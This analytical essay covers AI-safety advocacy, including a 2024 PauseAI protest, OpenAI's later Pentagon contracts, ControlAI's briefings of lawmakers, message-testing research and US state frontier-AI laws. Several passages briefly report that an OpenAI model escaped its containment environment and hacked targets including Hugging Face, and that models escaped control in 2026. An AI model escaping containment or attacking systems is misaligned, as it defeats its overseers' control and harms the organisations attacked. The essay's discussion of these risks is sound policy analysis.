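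Habryka objected to the choice of cause as well as the wording. He had gone to an earlier PauseAI protest but stayed away from this one. He saw little reason to think that working with the military increased existential risk, so he would not have considered ending that work progress. He also feared that if he came to "Pause AI" events, people would use his attendance to show support for demands on "some other random controversy". He found the framing somewhat deceptive, though not "super egregious", and sympathised with an organiser who had found errors in her theme after scheduling the event. If others felt as he did, the movement would lose some of its most committed supporters by protesting over other issues, and organisers might not notice because those people would stay at home.

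The Pentagon was more relevant to extinction risk than Habryka allowed. Samin had warned in 2023 that a military might want to get dangerous AI before its enemies did. A protest could therefore have opposed military contracts as a step towards an AI race between states. Elmore did not make that connection in the announcement, and instead asked readers to distrust OpenAI for changing its rules.

A commenter, JWS, called the affair "a massive storm in a teacup". Samin had asked the community to design mechanisms that would catch misleading messages before they went out. JWS asked whether he wanted a central body to scan every press release, and argued that communities enforce their norms by arguing about them in public, as everyone in the thread was already doing. JWS would not necessarily have framed the protest as Elmore did, but expected the framing to matter much less than the quarrel over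 it. That seems right for one evening's protest by a few dozen people. Loose wording matters more if the same group also uses it when writing for legislators, the readers Samin had worried about in 2023.

### OpenAI's military work since the protest

OpenAI did soon take on more military work. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the weapons company Anduril to build systems against hostile drones (Axios, *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan*, 2024). In June 2025 it won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI (2025) said the contract covered administration, health care for service members and their families, and cyber defence. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the department's description also included frontline warfighting, and the government initially committed just under $2 million. By the standard Samin applied to the flyer, OpenAI's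 description was also misleading, because it left out what readers would most have wanted to know.

OpenAI's military work grew again in February 2026, when the company put a version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform with 3 million users. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) said this built on its earlier work with DARPA. Days later, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI's technology would turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for drones. Two people familiar with the project said the technology would not operate the swarm or choose targets.

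At the end of that month OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, quotes a clause that permits "all lawful purposes". The company also lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language on weapons is narrower than the red line, because it forbids the AI to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says that its safety systems and cloud-only deployment rule out the other uses that the red line covers.

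The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes contract papers that allow OpenAI engineers to work alongside combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. One document includes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft and that OpenAI rejected the wording. A government lawyer had first confirmed that it was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation, according to Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former US Army secretary, according to Rogelberg's *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (2026). The same month, it gave NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI, according to Tucker's *OpenAI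 gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026).

Elmore was therefore right that OpenAI would move towards military work. It is harder to say that the cybersecurity project led to it. Google, Anthropic and xAI signed similar prototype contracts in 2025, and Google dropped its own limits on weapons and surveillance work that year. The whole industry was moving towards work for the Pentagon, and OpenAI would probably have done the same without the DARPA project. OpenAI still says its models will not direct autonomous weapons, so it has not openly accepted the work Elmore feared most, but anti-drone systems and use for "all lawful purposes" go far beyond veterans' health.

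None of this makes the 2024 announcement accurate. People who read it at the time formed a false belief about what OpenAI was already doing. If Elmore had presented military work as a forecast, she would have been accurate then and could now point to a successful prediction.

### A borrowed grievance

Unlike the campaigns Samin attacked in 2023, the protest did not conceal extinction risk. The announcement mentioned it, and the organisers' name stated their larger demand. But the smaller demand had the same flaw as his hypothetical law against jailbreaks, because OpenAI could have met it in full by ending its work with the Pentagon and kept training the same models.

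A protest can have this problem even when its grievance is accurate. In March 2026 about three dozen people protested at OpenAI over its classified agreement with the Pentagon, which by then was real. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes protesters who worried about surveillance, billionaires, data centres and Donald Trump. David Krueger, a computer scientist who told them that AI "will kill everybody", hoped to build a broad coalition out of these concerns. But anger at the deal had led many of the protesters simply to switch from ChatGPT to the AI of another company in the same race, and several professed loyalty to Anthropic's Claude.

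It is unclear whether the 2024 protest did any harm. Samin could name one person who lost interest in attending, but no official, journalist or voter whom the announcement had turned against a pause. He thought the event had gone mostly well apart from its message. The press coverage was mixed. VentureBeat repeated that the Pentagon was a client without explaining the work, while The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* mentioned cybersecurity and called AGI the protesters' main concern. Jason's disillusioned reader remains hypothetical, because nobody seems to have asked the people who saw the flyer what they later thought of PauseAI.

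## What campaigns and laws since 2025 show about the argument

Since the protest, campaigners and researchers have measured how audiences respond to warnings about AI, and American states have passed the kind of law Samin worried about.

### Briefing lawmakers about extinction

Samin claimed in 2023 that politicians could understand the argument about extinction if somebody explained it. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, has since tried explaining it to several hundred politicians. In late 2024 its staff began approaching British parliamentarians they did not know, briefing them on the risk and asking them to sign a public statement. By 5 May 2026 they had 125 signatures from more than 160 meetings, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting, about 48.5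 per cent signed.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of leading AI companies want "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority. It says that specialised AI helps growth and public services, while superintelligence "would compromise national and global security". It asks Britain to introduce the binding regulation it has promised. The signers range from John McDonnell on the Labour left to Sir Desmond Swayne on the Conservative right.

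The first MPs and assistants to see this text all wrongly predicted that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. One of ControlAI's advisers describes this in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (2026) and admits to having believed them at times. A signature is also better evidence than the friendly reception Samin had warned against trusting, because the politician's name appears in public.

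The text is still easier to sign than it looks. Its sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said, and a politician who cares mainly about national security can agree with the rest. Signers do not commit to stopping anyone from building superintelligence.

Signers of the Canadian version go further and want Canada to negotiate an international regime that prohibits superintelligence and verifies compliance, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. By August 2026, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* listed more than 30 Canadian supporters. One employee had already met 100 Canadian lawmakers by the spring, so the share who signed seems to be lower than in Britain. The Canadian campaign is younger, which may explain some of the difference. By August, ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers across Britain, Canada,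 Germany and the United States, up from the 279 that Andrea (2026) reported in March in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*. The British total was still "over 125".

lgonza compared the campaign with eight other British ones and found it among the fastest. Zero Hour, for example, gained the support of about 45 parliamentarians a year for a climate and nature bill, a far more familiar cause. But nobody briefed half the lawmakers on extinction and the other half on jobs or bioweapons, so the signatures may be due as much to persistent, well-prepared advisers as to the argument. Lawmakers who accept an invitation from strangers are also probably more curious than their colleagues. The comparison of campaigns comes from members of Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found.

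In the United States, Nate Soares argued for the same approach in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argues that listeners treat the danger as shameful if the speaker seems embarrassed by it. He recalls a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest risk other guests dared to mention was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start within three years.

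Soares reports that he and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to comment on their book, and five praised it strongly. Most of the famous people they emailed without an introduction did not answer, and most elected officials declined to comment. None of the members of Congress who praised the book in private had agreed to endorse it publicly. These responses support Samin's belief that officials can understand the argument, but not his hope that they will act on it.

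Samin's *How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat*, from November 2025, shows how campaigners without a technical background can follow his 2023 recommendation. He tells people who rely on experts to say so openly, and to say that they find it insane for the world to race ahead while those experts are afraid. He also advises them to work out which facts the listener is missing and supply those, whatever argument first persuaded the speaker. He thinks honesty is a practical advantage because the other side has more money to spend on misleading arguments and would win a contest of them.

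Samin has tried to automate this method with a chatbot that answers people's objections to the idea that AI will kill everyone. Only 24 people gave the first ratings, and Samin thought most of those who gave it zero were effective altruists or already convinced, so the scores are a poor guide to how it affects strangers.

### Where to begin with everyone else

Tests on the general public give less support for opening with extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The researchers suggest that reminders of death make people defensive and that few people can relate an AI takeover to anything they have experienced. They also found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed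 near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

Will Petillo, a PauseAI campaigner who rejects the argument that advocacy backfires, similarly reported in April 2025 that between a quarter and a half of passers-by were open to hearing about existential risk, a subject many campaigners had assumed the public would laugh at. Most of the others responded better to jobs, deepfakes or military uses.

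Trippenbach and colleagues argue that mobilising people around everyday worries will create demand for measures against AI's larger risks. Their test supports the idea that everyday worries can mobilise people, but it does not show that someone who joins a campaign over jobs will later support a ban on superintelligence, which is the step Samin doubted.

In the largest experiments on the subject, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities. Participants who read apocalyptic warnings remained just as alert to current problems. Campaigners can therefore mention extinction without making people care less about bias or disinformation, but this finding does not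 show whether the warnings persuade anyone to support a prohibition.

Kestin and Soares (2026) studied persuasion more directly in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They surveyed the audience before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard, where a moderator put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development ends in extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

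These people chose to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and most began with a far higher estimate than the public or AI researchers would give. There was no control group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Still, the result suggests that an hour of explanation can change newcomers' views in a way that a one-line message cannot.

A real incident may persuade people more than warnings from the heads of AI companies. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes tests in which groups of conservative and liberal Americans used dials to record their reactions to scripts about AI risk. The July script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced the warnings with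 the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it and hacked targets including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

The size of the effect is uncertain because focus groups are small and the firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds. Samin had feared that a warning shot would only make AI look like a powerful gun, but in this incident the AI acted on its own. Somebody still had to tell the participants about it, which fits his view that people need such events explained to them.

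Engagious recommends starting with jobs, children and data centres, then moving to the Hugging Face incident, catastrophe and finally regulation. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* similarly advises people to begin with shared values and the listener's worries, and ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* tells them to "start where they are". All three still get to extinction or loss of control within the same conversation. Samin had already accepted this order for meetings with policymakers. He objected to campaigners who never get to extinction risk.

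### Data centres and state laws

Opposition to data centres is the clearest recent example of a movement that could slow AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), citing a CNBC count, reports that American voters decided 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November 2026 and sided against data centres in nearly all of them. Besides bills and water, opponents cited air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). A town that refuses a data centre does not limit what a company may train elsewhere, but if enough towns refuse, computing power becomes scarcer and training slows.

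The state laws on frontier AI, the most advanced models, come closer to Samin's hypothetical. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with incident reports due within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

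California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include a model that evades its developer's control, alongside help with biological weapons, although the threshold is harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, which is far below extinction. The weakness is in the duties, none of which requires a company to get permission before a training run. A developer that publishes its framework, passes its audit and reports on time can still train something it cannot control.

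An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, shows how hard it is to tell whether more candour about extinction would have produced a stronger law. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for real enforcement powers. The legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it anyway. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares thought politicians had taken it for ordinary interference with a promising industry, because measures such as annual reports didn't fit a threat to everyone's lives. He conceded that the evidence fitted both explanations. California later passed SB 53, which requires less of developers. This gives the drafter's view some support, but nobody has tried the kind of bill Soares wanted.

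Politicians continued to call for stronger AI laws in 2026, which one would not expect if weak laws blocked stronger ones. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers any system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Individuals who break it could go to prison for up to 20 years. The week before, California's governor had ordered officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies, as Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports. In October, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, also called for a ban on superintelligence. A congresswoman made a similar demand after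 the November elections, as Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports.

Sanders introduced a bill in June to tax the stock of the largest AI companies and put the proceeds in a public fund. His interest in the economics of AI evidently did not stop him from taking up extinction risk three months later.

This counts against a strong version of Samin's claim, but it does not refute the mechanism he described. He expected trouble after companies had met a law's conditions and an advocate returned to ask for more. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, and the Sanders bill has little chance in a Republican Congress, so no stricter bill has yet come close enough to passing for a weaker law to obstruct it. The incidents of 2026 also make the laws' influence hard to isolate. *Leading the Future stumbles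 as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) links the rogue AI incidents and the backlash to the political failure of a fund that had raised over $100 million to discourage AI regulation. That backlash might have outweighed any harm the state laws did.

Britain has an example of the course Samin preferred. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who signed ControlAI's statement, proposed an amendment in March 2026 that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. He later introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to make developing superintelligence a crime. He had heard about extinction at the start, so there was no hidden motive for him to discover when the campaign asked for more. But Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. Neither route has yet produced a law that could stop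 the training of a superintelligence.

### Governments and the hacking model

Samin warned that governments would want whatever campaigners called dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so much better at hacking that only selected organisations could have it. They were to use it to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic chose this restriction itself, but its announcement also publicised the model's hacking ability. An intelligence agency that wanted such a model after April had therefore learned of it from the developer, regardless of what pause campaigners had written.

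Government interest in AI also had older and better-funded sources than advocacy. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI companies came before Mythos. If British ministers came to see AI as a source of power, they could have got that idea from the industry or its supporters. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and these groups from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI.

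By the autumn, the American government's response to AI risk was mixed. Fortune reported that President Trump resisted calls for more oversight, even from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In October a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting. Hashim and Irwin report that it asked Emil Michael, who became the Pentagon's research chief in 2025, to set up a system for reporting incidents, and commissioned a study of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Samin had thought officials would overlook the last of these. Advocates may have helped to get it included, but so may the incidents that summer in which models escaped control.

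Explaining the danger does not always stop people from wanting to race. Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which competition between America and China leads to disaster. Soares recounts that an interviewer then asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he did not know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up "enslaved" to its AI. Some of Soares's friends took this as proof that Vance was set on racing, while Soares was glad that he had engaged with the question at all. Some of the conservative men in the Engagious groups had the same fear about China, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. Samin's remedy seems to need such an agreement too, since a government that believes superintelligence would kill everyone may still race if it thinks its rival does not believe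 this.

Mythos also tested Samin's prediction that defenders would patch flaws first, and Project Glasswing followed that plan closely. But an outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Contrary to what Samin had expected, a model that improves mainly at exploitation helps attackers more, so defenders had an advantage because they got it first.

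That advantage does not last long. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. By October, models that anyone can download were six to seven months behind the best in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). By December, nobody had shut down the internet or caused society to collapse. This is consistent with Samin's scepticism about the campaign page he criticised, though the restricted release may partly explain it.

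In the Hugging Face incident, the attacker was the model itself. That fits Samin's view that a model escaping is a greater danger than criminals, but people survived this escape and had time to respond.
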